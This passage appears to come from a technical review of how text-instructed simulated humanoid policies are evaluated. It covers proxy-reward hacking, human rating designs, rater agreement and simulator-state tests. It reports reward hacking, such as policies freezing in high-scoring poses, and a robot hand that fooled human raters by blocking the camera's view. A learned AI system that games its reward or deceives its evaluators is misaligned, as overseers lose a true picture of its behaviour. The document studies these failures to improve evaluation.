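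The left side is the gain in the proxy $R_1$ from one step of training, divided by the distance between the points $\eta$ for the old and new policies. On the right, $\theta$ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward, and $\lVert M_\tau R_1\rVert$ is the size of the proxy after $M_\tau$ removes the parts that cannot affect how policies rank. The less one trusts the proxy, the larger $\theta$ is and the sooner training has to stop. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise.

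Nobody knows $\theta$ for "a humanoid robot kneeling", and estimating $\eta$ for a whole body would take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Instead, people usually stop training when some other measure of quality stops improving. *EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes text-to-motion generators, recommends early stopping based on a separate validation set. In its example, the prompt asks for a person who stands up, lifts the right foot and sets it back down, but a generator trained for too long may make the figure lift its foot repeatedly.

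*MotionRFT* (2026) looked for such damage using measures of physical quality. After single-reward fine-tuning with EasyTune's method, a matching model ranked the right caption first for 56.8% of generated motions, up from 50.4%. Jitter rose from 0.0101 to 0.0127, which *MotionRFT* treats as a small loss of quality. The rise is weak evidence of hacking, because jitter is still below the 0.0219 measured in real recordings. The matching score is more suspicious, because it exceeds the 51.1% that real recordings reach with their own captions.

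### Humanoids that barely walk when told to walk

Luo and colleagues compared several rewards on the prompt "a person walking". With the CLIP reward, the humanoid stayed upright but hardly moved. CLIP scores each frame separately, so a still body in a pose that resembles walking can get as much reward per timestep as one that walks, with less risk of falling.

Training with ViCLIP, a related model that scores short stretches of video, did get the humanoid to take steps, but it walked sideways with a lopsided posture. This policy scored 25.51 on the benchmark's own walking reward, compared with 145.60 for a policy trained on Luo and colleagues' video-based reward and 275.06 for one trained directly on the benchmark's reward. Most of Luo and colleagues' raters still accepted the sideways walk as a match for the prompt, which does not say that the person walks forwards. A user who wanted ordinary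 walking would probably not accept it.

The clearest examples of frozen policies in these experiments come from a simulated dog. When told to walk, it moved into a pose and held it under both the CLIP and the ViCLIP reward.

Bora reports a similar failure from 2026, in which a humanoid that was supposed to lift one leg kept both feet on the ground. The training program made the task harder whenever the average error in following a reference motion stayed below 0.25 radians. The error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the program raised the difficulty as fast as its settings allowed. The hip of the leg that should have lifted missed its target by as much as 1.03 radians (about 59 degrees), but averaging over all the joints and the whole motion hid this. A check for falls missed the failure too, because a robot with both feet down does not fall. The evidence comes from a single robot and one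 continuous line of training, but the problem comes from the arithmetic of averaging, so it would affect other humanoids too.

### Reward hacking, failed learning or an impossible task

A humanoid may do the wrong thing because of reward hacking, because the learning algorithm failed to find a behaviour that the reward favours, or because the body can't do what the instruction asks. A useful test is to put the simulated body into a correct pose, or play back a correct motion, and compute the reward for it.

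| Explanation | Reward the policy earns | Reward for a correct example | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | high | about the same or lower | a better reward fixes the behaviour |
| Failed learning | low | clearly higher | other seeds or longer training succeed |
| Impossible task | high or low | a still picture may score well, but no rollout can hold the pose | a physical check fails, whatever the reward |

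The explanations can overlap. A policy may settle on a wrong behaviour that scores fairly well, even though the right one would score better. More training might help in that case, but not if the wrong behaviour scores highest.

Changing only the reward can help identify the cause. In the texture experiment, the same body knelt far more often after the colours changed, so the task was not impossible. The experiment does not show whether the failed rollouts had high CLIP rewards, so they could be examples of reward hacking or of failed learning. Luo and colleagues used a diffusion model for the reward and trained a humanoid to stand with its hands on its hips. Their humanoid was not identical to the one Rocamonde and colleagues used, but the result makes it more likely that CLIP, rather than the body, caused the failures at that pose.

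Rocamonde and colleagues also report a case that looks like failed learning, in a standard task where a car has to reach the top of a hill. With the default drawing, the CLIP reward peaked at roughly the right place but did not rise steadily along the way, and they could not train a successful policy. With a more realistic hill and car, and the neutral second sentence described earlier, the reward rose more smoothly and training succeeded.

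Checking the reference motion can reveal that a task is impossible, as it did for Bora's leg-lifting robot. To stand still on one leg, a body needs its centre of mass above the supporting foot, but in the reference motion it was 0.21 metres to the side. Before finding this, Bora had tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each changed the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot onto one leg. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 0.02 metres. When Bora played back the corrected motion without a learned policy, the raised foot stayed off the ground throughout, so the robot could lift its leg, but not in the way the original reference required.

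The same check could help explain why Humanoid-v4 never stood on one leg. If no pose puts the centre of mass above one foot, the task is impossible. If some pose does, the task may still be impossible, because a round foot can roll.

### Plotting the reward against another measure

The basic way to detect reward hacking is to plot the reward during training alongside a measure of the intended behaviour that the policy was not trained on. If both rise, training is probably going in the right direction. If the reward rises while the other measure stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. If both stay flat, it is more likely that the policy failed to learn or that the task is impossible.

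Gumbsch and colleagues' plot for the nut task is an extreme example, in which one curve climbs while the other stays at zero throughout. Skalse and colleagues describe a less obvious pattern from earlier work, in which both curves rise together for a while and then the true reward suddenly collapses. A researcher who checked only the first part of training would conclude that the reward was sound.

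Luo and colleagues plotted their video-based walking reward, and it rose together with the benchmark's walking reward over five seeds, which is good evidence that it encouraged walking. Even so, the policy ended with little more than half the walking score of one trained directly on the benchmark's reward. Part of this gap may be unfair to the method, because the benchmark can require a speed that the prompt does not mention. But a reward that correlates well with success can still score the wrong behaviour highest.

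Most text goals have no second measure, so someone has to supply one. For kneeling, a program could count the steps in which both knees touch the floor. Otherwise, a person could rate a few rollouts from each of about ten checkpoints spread across training. This would take more work than rating only the final policy, but it would show whether the behaviour had been better earlier. *EasyTune*'s advice to stop early needs such a measure, because validation results based on the same text-matching score could keep rising while the figure goes on lifting its foot.

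The second measure can also be misleading. During training, Bora's robot appeared to lift its foot to 61–69% of the target height. Reinforcement learning adds random variation to the commands so that the policy tries new movements, and this variation was tipping the foot onto its toe. Without it, the policy did not lift the foot at all. Bora recommends testing policies with the random variation switched off and counting a foot as lifted only when it presses on the ground with less than 1 newton of force.

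A measure also becomes less independent when researchers use it to make decisions. If they revise the reward ten times and keep the version with the most knee contact, they have begun to optimise knee contact, and could select a version in which the humanoid falls forward onto its knees. They would then need a check they had not used to make that choice, such as ratings from people who had not seen the earlier versions.

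## How well do people judge videos of the behaviour?

Most people can recognise kneeling, even if they couldn't write a formula for it. So when the simulator has no score for a behaviour, researchers often show someone a video and ask whether the humanoid did what the text described. How useful the answer is depends on the exact question, what the video shows and what the rater already knows. Four designs are common: labelling how long the behaviour lasts, voting yes or no, choosing between two videos, and rating on a scale.

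### Labelling how long the behaviour lasts

Rocamonde and colleagues used this design for their eight humanoid tasks. For each task, one rater watched 100 rollouts of the selected policy and labelled how many steps in each met the written condition. A rollout counted as a success if at least half of its steps met the condition.

| Success rate | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, side splits |
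| 64% | hands on hips |
| 0% | standing on one leg, arms crossed |

Labels of this kind show how consistently a particular policy performs the task, and whether the humanoid holds the pose or only passes through it. They don't measure naturalness, since a stiff, awkward kneel scores as well as a relaxed one. Because all 100 rollouts for a task come from one policy, a rate of 100% doesn't show that a second training run would also produce a policy that kneels.

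The rater was one of the researchers and therefore knew which result would support the method. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol "very basic" and possibly biased, and they put videos online so that others could judge. Bias probably matters little for kneeling, where the largest CLIP model led to 100% success and each smaller one to 0%, because a lenient rater could hardly create a gap that wide. It matters more for hands on hips, where a rater could either accept or reject a hand held somewhere between the hips and the chest. With only one rater, nobody can tell how much of the 64% success rate depends on such decisions.

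Labelling also takes a lot of time. Eight tasks with 100 rollouts each make 800 videos, and every change to the method needs a new set. On the three tasks that fell short of 100%, Rocamonde and colleagues also tried adding the neutral second sentence to the reward, at three strengths. It didn't help, but they said the cost of human evaluation ruled out a more thorough study.

### Voting on whether the video fits the text

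Luo and colleagues recruited 25 paid participants through the study-recruitment website Prolific. The participants watched one video from each trained policy and said whether it sufficiently matched the prompt. A policy passed if a majority said yes. Participants also saw two policies for the same prompt and chose the more natural one. One policy was trained with the diffusion-based reward that Luo and colleagues propose, and the other with a similarity reward (CLIP for poses, ViCLIP for walking).

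| Prompt | Similarity reward: accepted? | Diffusion reward: accepted? | Chose the diffusion policy as more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | yes | yes | 62.5% |
| "a person doing splits" | yes | yes | 62.5% |
| "a person kneeling" | no | yes | 70.8% |
| "a person walking" | yes | yes | 84.0% |
| "a dog standing" | no | yes | 87.5% |
| "a dog walking" | no | yes | 76.0% |

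These participants had no stake in the outcome, so a yes vote is good evidence that ordinary viewers recognise the behaviour from its description. Two policies for the simulated dog earned similar scores on a benchmark's walking reward, 63.15 for one trained on Text2Reward's code and 60.20 for one trained on the diffusion-based reward, but the participants accepted only the second, which visibly took steps.

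However, a majority vote doesn't record the margin, because 13 yes votes out of 25 give the same result as all 25. It also can't show how often a policy succeeds, because there is only one video per policy.

The word "sufficiently" also lets each participant set their own standard. The humanoid that was judged to be kneeling had knelt on all fours earlier in training but ended up on one knee. The rater for Rocamonde and colleagues required both knees on the floor and would have failed it, so comparing the two kneeling results directly is misleading.

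### Choosing between two videos

Asking people to choose between two videos can separate policies that both pass a vote. For "a person walking", the participants accepted both policies, but 84% found one more natural. For the lotus position and the splits, only 62.5% favoured one policy, which could easily happen by chance with about 25 people. A choice also shows only which video people think is better, so they will still pick one even if neither humanoid kneels when it should.

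Comparisons suit qualities that people find hard to put into numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when they judged simulated robots. They used the comparisons as training feedback. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one, marks them as equal, or says that they can't be compared. A program then looks for a reward function that makes these choices likely. If that function gives the two clips total rewards of $S_1$ and $S_2$, the program assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

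$$\hat P=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 raises the leading clip's chance to 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so even a vastly better clip wins only 95% of the time. They chose the 10% figure rather than measuring it, but it allows for mistakes in a single person's choice.

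Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), contrasts this with a reward function that took two hours to write by hand and produced a less elegant flip. A backflip suits human judgement because it is easy to recognise and hard to define. But the researchers made the comparisons and decided which flip was more elegant themselves, so a sceptical reader has to judge from the published videos.

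*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) used comparisons to evaluate finished policies. Forty-six university students watched pairs of clips, each about 10 seconds long, from two controllers for a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. The new controller used a tracker trained on recordings of people, while the older one learned each task from its reward alone. The students found the new controller more natural in 96% of responses and the two equally natural in the other 4%, even though the older controller earned more reward on the stairs, where it rolled up the steps.

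That leaves little doubt about which controller looks more natural. It isn't evidence about text alignment, because the tasks had no written instructions. If the instruction had been to climb the stairs, asking which video looked more natural wouldn't have settled whether rolling counts as climbing.

The answer options also affect the result. In *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025), 200 crowd workers compared two clips of about four seconds, choosing once which better matched the text and once which showed the person handling the object better. They could not answer "equal" or "neither", so a worker who thought both clips were wrong still had to choose one.

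Adding a "neither" option would let people record that both methods failed. Suppose the instruction is to lift a chair overhead, walk and put it down, and both humanoids drop the chair. A forced choice would still count this as a win for one method.

Real recordings give comparisons a fixed reference point. In *Think Before You Move* (2025), which presents a text-to-motion generator, 38 participants chose which of two clips looked more like a real person and which fitted the text better. Against recordings of real people, the generated motion won about 40% of the time. It would have won 50% if participants couldn't tell the two apart, and 40% if they recognised the real person in one pair out of five and guessed in the rest. This is an impressive result for the generator, but it also suggests that individual choices become unreliable when both motions are good.

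### Rating on a scale

A rating scale lets raters mark every video as bad and lets a study cover several methods at once. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had 57 people use a five-point scale to rate policies trained from written tasks. The four robots included a duck and a gorilla but no humanoid. The full system, which revises both the reference motion and the reward after watching the policy fail, averaged 3.97. A version that never revised the reference motion averaged 3.60, and one modelled on Eureka averaged 2.10.

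The ranking is clear, but the ratings are hard to interpret. An average of 3 could come from uniformly mediocre behaviour or from equal numbers of perfect and useless attempts, so it can't be converted into a success rate. The raters considered whether the robot did the task and how well it did it, but the main results give one rating per robot. A low rating could therefore mean the wrong behaviour or a clumsy version of the right one.

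Written definitions for each point on the scale help with this. *TAME* (2026), a method for editing the motion of humanoid skeletons by text, uses three points for text alignment:

1. The motion is completely different from the instruction.
2. The motion follows only some parts of the instruction.
3. The motion fully follows the instruction.

Participants give this rating regardless of how good the motion looks, and they rate plausibility separately. Each set of videos also includes the true target motion, which helps in interpreting the scores. If these raters give the true motion an average of only 2.5, for example, a method that averages 2.4 is doing well.

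*ECHO-G* (2026), which generates gestures for a humanoid to make while speaking, had 45 participants rate videos of the Unitree G1 on a five-point scale. They rated one criterion at a time, with separate pools of clips for human-likeness, rhythm and motion quality. The gestures averaged 3.45 for human-likeness, 3.31 for rhythm and 3.70 for motion quality, so matching the rhythm of speech is probably the weakest point. However, the videos were kinematic renderings, in which software puts the robot into each pose without simulating any forces. The ratings therefore apply to the planned gestures, and a robot performing them might wobble or fall.

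Some people also give higher marks than others. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), which studied simulated agents that were not humanoids, had each participant rate policies from both methods and compared the two averages person by person. A strict rater's averages are lower for both methods by a similar amount, so the difference between them changes little.

### Who is watching, and how carefully

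Researchers who rate their own method know which answer they hope for. This applies to the kneeling labels, the backflip, and the humanoid that Luo and colleagues trained to stand with its hands on its hips, since they checked that pose by eye and did not ask their participants to judge it.

The usual remedy is blinding, which means hiding from the rater which method produced each video. *ECHO-G* hid the names of the methods, put the videos in random positions and rendered them all the same way. Without matched rendering, raters could learn to recognise a method by its background or camera angle. Blinding is harder when a study has only one method, because the rater knows where every video comes from. Mixing in rollouts from weaker policies would solve that.

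Paid strangers don't have this conflict of interest, but some don't watch carefully. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* recruited 40 people and excluded 10 who failed questions about the behaviour they were supposed to look for. When one of the remaining 30 gave a wrong answer about what happened in a video, the researchers also dropped that person's rating of it.

All 38 participants in *Think Before You Move* passed a much easier attention check, a message telling them to select the motion on the right. This catches people who click without reading, but not people who misunderstood the prompt. A question about the instruction is a better test when participants are judging whether a humanoid followed it.

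Christiano and colleagues give some idea of how much human error reduces the value of feedback for training. They gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences and had them compare hundreds or thousands of clips. On simulated robot tasks with a known reward, the researchers could also compute the answers a perfectly accurate rater would have given. The human answers ranged from half as efficient for training as the computed ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

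On one task, with a simulated ant, the human answers were clearly better than the computed ones. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the ant was standing upright, and this apparently helped it learn. One phrase in the instructions can therefore change what raters reward, which is a good reason to publish the exact wording.

Clip length also matters. The contractors saw clips of one or two seconds and usually answered within five. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, so they chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. This is efficient for collecting training feedback but too short for evaluating many text goals. Two seconds of kneeling don't show whether the humanoid stays down, and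 judging "kneel, then stand up" requires a clip that covers both actions.

### What the camera hides

Even careful, impartial raters can misjudge a behaviour when the video doesn't show enough. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object using human comparisons of its videos. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the evaluators because the flat image gave them little sense of the distance between the hand and the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

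People approved when the robot held its hand in line with the object, and training reinforced what they approved, so the robot needed no intention to deceive them. A CLIP reward, which replaces the person with an image encoder, can go wrong in the same way. This is a reason to keep some human raters out of training, because a policy can't have adapted to the mistakes of people whose judgements it never learned from.

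That protection is weaker if the raters watch video from the same camera used to compute the reward. A policy trained on one view may learn a pose that looks like kneeling only from that angle, and the raters would be judging the same misleading view that CLIP scored.

Even without any such adaptation, the camera can make a fair judgement impossible. The standard camera for Humanoid-v4 moves with the body, and Rocamonde and colleagues replaced it with a fixed one partly because some of their tasks were impossible to evaluate from the original position. With a single fixed camera in front, a knee slightly above the floor can still look as if it is touching, and the trunk can hide a hand. Cao and colleagues rendered every *NextMotionQA* clip from the front, and they note that this shows the back of the body poorly. A simulator can replay a rollout from any angle, so adding a side view takes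 little work.

Video doesn't show forces, however many cameras are used. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large joint torques from the standard robot tasks they used, because a person can't see torque in a video. A simulated humanoid could kneel convincingly while its motors apply more torque than any real robot's could, and raters would still pass it.

### How far experts agree

Even experts with plenty of time can disagree about a movement. In the pilot study by Cao and colleagues, three experts, all co-authors, answered questions about movement clips. They worked separately, could pause and replay each clip as often as they liked, and did not see the benchmark's answers or each other's. All three gave the benchmark's answer on 34.3% of the questions, and at least one did on 74.3%.

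Matching the benchmark is different from agreeing with each other, which researchers often measure with a statistic called kappa. Fleiss' kappa is the version for three or more raters:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer, averaged over all the questions. $\bar P_e$ is the share expected to agree by chance if everyone answered at random with the same overall mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

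The experts reached a kappa of 0.46, which Cao and colleagues call moderate. If half of all answers to a yes-or-no question were yes, two raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that they agree 73% of the time.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. If several people rate a good kneeling policy and 95% of their answers are yes, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement rate of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Reporting the plain rate of agreement next to kappa helps, as does including enough failures for the raters to distinguish from successes. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the raters are right. Three people watching the robot hand from the same camera could all agree that it was holding the object when it wasn't.

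The experts' confidence correlated only weakly (0.27) with whether their answers were correct. They were highly confident on 69.2% of the items, but about a third of those answers, or nearly a quarter of all answers, did not match the benchmark.

Some of these answers were not really mistakes, because the pilot also revealed faulty questions, such as those that didn't specify whether a reach involves the hand or the arm. A model designed for this kind of question scored 57.8%, about five points above the experts' average, but it may have done better just by learning the benchmark's conventions.

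Kappa is the more informative result here because it doesn't depend on the benchmark's answers. It suggests that the experts read the questions or the movements differently. It is uncertain whether people would disagree as much about a humanoid. "Are both knees on the floor?" is a clearer question than many in the pilot, so raters would probably agree on it more often. But the experts did worst on questions about body parts, so a single rater is not enough for instructions about body parts, such as "hands on hips" and "arms crossed".

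### What a sound protocol includes

A sound protocol for judging kneeling would start by defining in writing, before anyone has seen a rollout, whether one knee is enough and how long the humanoid has to stay down. At least three people who had not worked on the method would then rate each rollout independently. They would see the full rollout from the front and the side, as the physics engine executed it.

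To keep the raters blind, the researchers would mix in rollouts from other policies in random order and render them all the same way. The videos should include some obvious failures and some correct examples, to show whether the raters apply the condition as intended. Raters would judge text alignment and naturalness separately, and could answer "cannot tell". Labelling the correct steps is best suited to measuring a success rate. Paired comparisons are worth adding when two policies both succeed, to show which one moves better.

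The published results would include the exact instructions, the raw labels, the number of raters excluded and how often the rest agreed. They would also include every video the raters saw, since a few chosen examples can make almost any policy look good. A reader who thinks one knee is enough could then recount the successes from the videos.

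## What can be measured from the simulator's own state?

The physics engine holds the position, angle and speed of every body part, and it computes every contact in order to move the body. A program can read these numbers without a camera. For example, it can check whether a kneeling humanoid's knees touch the floor, which raters watching from the front can't always tell. A test built on these numbers gives the same answer every time and takes almost no computation to repeat, so it can cover thousands of rollouts, but someone first has to express the goal in those numbers.

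### A small test for kneeling

Suppose that "kneeling" means having both knees on the floor, with the trunk upright and the body at rest. A program could check this at each step $t$:

$$K_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h^{L}_t<0.1,\;\; h^{R}_t<0.1,\;\; \theta_t<30^\circ \text{ and } v_t<0.1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h^{L}_t$ and $h^{R}_t$ are the heights of the knee joints in metres, $\theta_t$ is the angle between the trunk and the vertical, and $v_t$ is the speed of the centre of mass in metres per second. The knee limit is above zero because the joint sits inside the leg. A rollout passes if $K_t=1$ for 50 steps in a row.

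This test correctly rejects a humanoid that passes through a kneeling pose as it falls, because it moves too fast, and one that lies flat, because its trunk is horizontal. But it wrongly accepts a humanoid that sits still on the floor with its legs stretched out in front, because its knees are low and its trunk is upright. It also accepts the lotus position, which Rocamonde and colleagues treated as a separate task.

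A rule that the pelvis must not touch the floor would exclude both of these postures. A humanoid could still pass by squatting on its toes with its knees just above the floor, so the test would also need to check for knee contact. Each added rule excludes a posture that someone has thought of, but a policy trained on the test might still pass by using an unforeseen one.

Published tests have similar gaps. Ma and colleagues evaluated Eureka partly on a benchmark of 20 tasks for a pair of simulated hands, each with a short success test. One task is to pick up an object and put it into a bucket, but the test checks only that the object and the bucket are less than 0.2 apart. An object lying next to the bucket could pass, depending on the bucket's size. In another task, the hands push two blocks to two goals. The test gives half credit if only the left block arrives and none if only the right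 one does, although the instruction treats the blocks alike.

### The environment's own reward

Many simulated environments come with their own reward, which researchers use to evaluate policies trained on a different reward. Luo and colleagues did this with the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies and tasks, whose reward for standing measures how straight the spine is. Over 300-step rollouts, a policy trained on their diffusion-based reward scored 254.43 and one trained on the CLIP reward scored 247.05, not far below the 287.68 from training on the standing reward itself. The first two scores differ by about 7 points, but the standard deviation across CLIP training runs was 16.90, so the scores don't show which method teaches standing better.

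A measure of the spine also can't distinguish goals that differ only in arm position. Luo and colleagues trained humanoids to stand with their hands on their hips or above their heads, and the standing reward would probably give both poses about the same score as plain standing.

For walking, they published both the benchmark's score and the verdict of their 25 viewers, so readers can compare the two. In the table, LIV is a CLIP-like similarity model that other researchers had fine-tuned on robot videos.

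| Reward used in training | Humanoid's walking score | Viewers accepted the humanoid? | Dog's walking score | Viewers accepted the dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | 0.65 | no | 16.86 | no |
| Text2Reward's code | 3.35 | no | 63.15 | no |
| ViCLIP | 25.51 | yes | 14.67 | no |
| Diffusion-based reward | 145.60 | yes | 60.20 | yes |
| The benchmark's own reward | 275.06 | yes | 280.07 | yes |

For the humanoid, every accepted policy scored higher than every rejected one, so a pass mark of 20 would match the viewers' verdicts. No pass mark works for the dog, because viewers accepted only one of the two policies that scored just over 60. The gap between those two scores is well within the standard deviation of 8.82 for the diffusion-based runs. Text2Reward's code could use the dog's speed, direction and joint positions, and the benchmark score also depends on this kind of data. A policy trained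 with such code may therefore earn part of the benchmark score without appearing to walk.

The humanoid that walked sideways scored 25.51, less than a tenth of what training on the benchmark's reward achieved, yet viewers accepted it. One reason may be that the score is an average over five training runs, while viewers watched a single video. The standard deviation across runs is 40.45, which is larger than the average. Four runs at about 5 and one at about 105 would produce roughly these figures, so viewers may have accepted a run that was much better than the average suggests. A fairer comparison would use the benchmark's score for the rollout they saw.

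### A faster runner and a preferred one

Speed is one of the easiest things to read from a simulator. Ma and colleagues evaluated Eureka's rewards for the humanoid by forward speed alone. The policy trained on Eureka's reward reached 7.68 in the simulator's units on MuJoCo's humanoid, compared with 5.92 for the official hand-written reward. This comparison shows which policy runs faster, but policies that reach the same speed can move very differently.

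Ma and colleagues therefore tried to teach a humanoid to run with a natural gait, which they considered hard to express as a score. They changed Eureka so that the language model wrote only one reward per round. A person watched the result and commented on it in everyday language, and this comment replaced the usual training statistics. Twenty students not involved in the research then watched two videos in random order and chose the runner they preferred.

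| Policy | Forward speed | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward from the ordinary search | 7.53 | 5 of 20 |
| Reward shaped by a person's comments | 5.58 | 15 of 20 |

The preferred runner was about 26% slower. If the students had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But they compared only one pair of videos, and another training run could have produced a different gait. Speed can still be a good measure, depending on the instruction. The first policy is better at "run forward as fast as possible", even if it looks awkward. The second is likely to be closer to what was meant by "run like a person", so ranking by speed would probably favour the wrong policy for that instruction.

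People can also misjudge a quantity that the simulator measures exactly. An appendix republished on HackerNoon describes a volunteer who, without knowing the task scores, watched six videos of simulated humanoids that were supposed to run. The volunteer noticed that two were spinning, compared the others by running speed, and picked one that scored 4.520 over one that scored 5.937. This is one person's choice, but it shows that a viewer can miss a difference of about a quarter when both humanoids run fast. There is little reason to ask viewers about speed when the simulator already records it.

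### What it means to follow a motion

When a system uses a generator and a tracker, the usual state-based measures compare the robot with its reference motion. *TEXEDO* gives a full set of definitions, which Cao and colleagues partly took over from earlier work on tracking. They stop a rollout at the first frame in which any of three things happens:

- The height of the pelvis differs from the reference by more than 0.25 metres.
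- The tilt of the pelvis differs too much. The program compares the vertical components of the two pelvis orientations, which run from −1 to 1, and allows a difference of up to 0.8.
- The height of a hand or foot, relative to the pelvis, differs by more than 0.25 metres.

The reference has $T$ frames, and the rollout stops at frame $\tau$. The rollout succeeds only if it reaches $\tau=T$ without exceeding any of these limits. Progress is the ratio $\tau/T$, so a robot that falls three quarters of the way through has a progress of 0.75.

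For the rollouts that succeed, Cao and colleagues also compute an average position error in millimetres:

$$E=\frac{1000}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left\lVert \tilde p^{\,\text{ref}}_{t,j}-\tilde p^{\,\text{rob}}_{t,j}\right\rVert$$

Here $\tilde p^{\,\text{ref}}_{t,j}$ and $\tilde p^{\,\text{rob}}_{t,j}$ are the positions of body part $j$ in the reference and on the robot, both relative to the pelvis, and $J$ is the number of parts. Similar formulas compare speeds and accelerations.

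These limits work well for detecting falls, but they are loose. If the reference is upright, the robot can tilt by about 78 degrees before the tilt rule ends the rollout, so the height rules probably catch most falls. A rollout can also succeed with a hand 20 centimetres too low throughout. For a prompt such as "a man raises his right hand to his head", that error would put the hand at the shoulder instead. The mistake may not be visible in the average error either, because a hand that is off by 200 millimetres adds less than 7 millimetres to an average over 30 body parts.

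None of the three rules uses the robot's horizontal position, so a robot that marches on the spot could succeed even though its reference walks three metres forward. The position error would not show this either, because positions are measured relative to the pelvis. The speed error might show it, depending on whether the program computes speeds relative to the room or to the body. For an instruction like "walk forward", an evaluator should therefore also report how far the robot travelled and in which direction.

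Leaving failed rollouts out of the position error prevents a robot lying on the floor from distorting the average. But it also means that a tracker can lower its error by falling during the hardest motions, so the error is only meaningful alongside the success rate.

### Choosing motions that the robot can execute

All of these measures take the reference as given, so they can't show whether it matches the sentence. Cao and colleagues' experiment, in which they chose among 32 generated motions for each prompt, shows how much this matters.

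Running all 32 in the simulator each time would have been too slow. Instead, they ran a large collection of motions through the tracker SONIC in advance and gave each a quality score:

$$Q^*=y\,\frac{1+0.4\,q}{1.4}+(1-y)\,0.6\,g\,q$$

In this formula, $y$ is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one, $g$ is the progress, and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the robot matched the speeds and accelerations of the reference. A successful rollout scores at least 0.71 and a failed one at most 0.6, so no failure can rank above a success. They then trained a small neural network to predict the score from the motion alone. On motions it had not seen in training, it identified 93% of those that would fail, and it scores 32 candidates in about 15 milliseconds.

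A second network rates how well each motion matches the prompt. *TEXEDO* discards candidates with a predicted quality of 0.8 or less, then ranks the rest by their match rating. For about 1% of prompts, no candidate exceeds 0.8, and the system uses the one with the highest predicted quality. The text-match scores in the table come from the VLM judges, not from the second network.

| How the motion was chosen | Text match | Tracking success | Position error (mm) |
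|---|---|---|---|
| A single motion, no choice | 5.722 | 0.873 | 44.34 |
| Best predicted execution | 4.924 | 0.990 | 38.15 |
| Best text match | 6.110 | 0.885 | 42.97 |
| Filter by execution, then best text match | 6.054 | 0.984 | 39.09 |

Someone who saw only the two columns on the right would have picked the method that follows instructions worst. In one example, the prompt describes a person who "rotates left 45 degrees while moving with difficulty". The motion chosen for execution had a predicted quality of 0.949, but the second network rated its match to the text at 0.014 out of 1. A stable, generic movement is easy to track but doesn't show the difficulty described in the prompt.

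Filtering before ranking avoids most of this loss, because several of the 32 motions are usually executable and at least one of those tends to fit the prompt reasonably well.

However, the conflict between execution and text match depends on the generator. When Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with another generator, Kimodo, without retraining their two networks, choosing for execution alone raised the text match slightly, from 4.823 to 5.020. Kimodo's motions were already easier to track, with 93.7% success before any selection, so choosing for execution may have favoured bland movements less. Filtering and then ranking reached a text match of only 5.381, compared with 5.717 when choosing for text match alone, so the filter also lowered text match more than it had with the first generator.

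A test on 50 prompts from an unfamiliar dataset shows even more clearly that tracking success doesn't measure whether the robot followed the words. With the combined rule, the robot kept its balance about as reliably as on familiar prompts, with a tracking success of 98.0% compared with 98.4%. But it did much less of what the prompts described, and its text match fell from 6.054 to 4.401.

### Thirty successes on a real robot

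Cao and colleagues reported 30 successes on a real G1, where success meant finishing without a fall or an early stop. This is a good result for balance. If the real robot failed as rarely as the simulated one, it would succeed 30 times in a row about 62% of the time, compared with only about 2% at the failure rate of unselected motions.

The figure doesn't show that the robot did what the 30 prompts asked. The robot could have passed "spinning in a circle in the air" by spinning on the ground. That run had the largest acceleration error of the 30, at 11.09 compared with an average of 2.67, so the robot followed its reference less smoothly than usual. But the error doesn't measure whether the reference itself left the ground.

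Three other prompts describe a person holding or carrying something, but the success rule doesn't require an object. A run without one may still satisfy someone who only wanted the gesture. Cao and colleagues write that the motions matched the intended behaviour and show pictures of several runs, but they report only success and tracking errors for each prompt. A few people who knew the prompts could have rated the 30 videos in an afternoon to test whether the humanoid followed the instructions as well as whether it kept its balance.

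### Combining state checks with judgement

Some current evaluations use state where it is available and leave the rest to people or models. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team does this task by task. Its agent plays in virtual worlds by keyboard and mouse, so this is not control of a humanoid's joints, but the problem of deciding success is the same. The team uses three kinds of evaluation:

1. In research environments, a program reads the state directly. For "lift the cube", it can check the cube's position.
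2. Commercial games don't usually expose their state, so a program looks for signs of success on the screen, such as a message that an item has been collected. It can also use the colours of pixels and the agent's own key presses.
3. Where nobody can easily write a test, five people independently rate each video.

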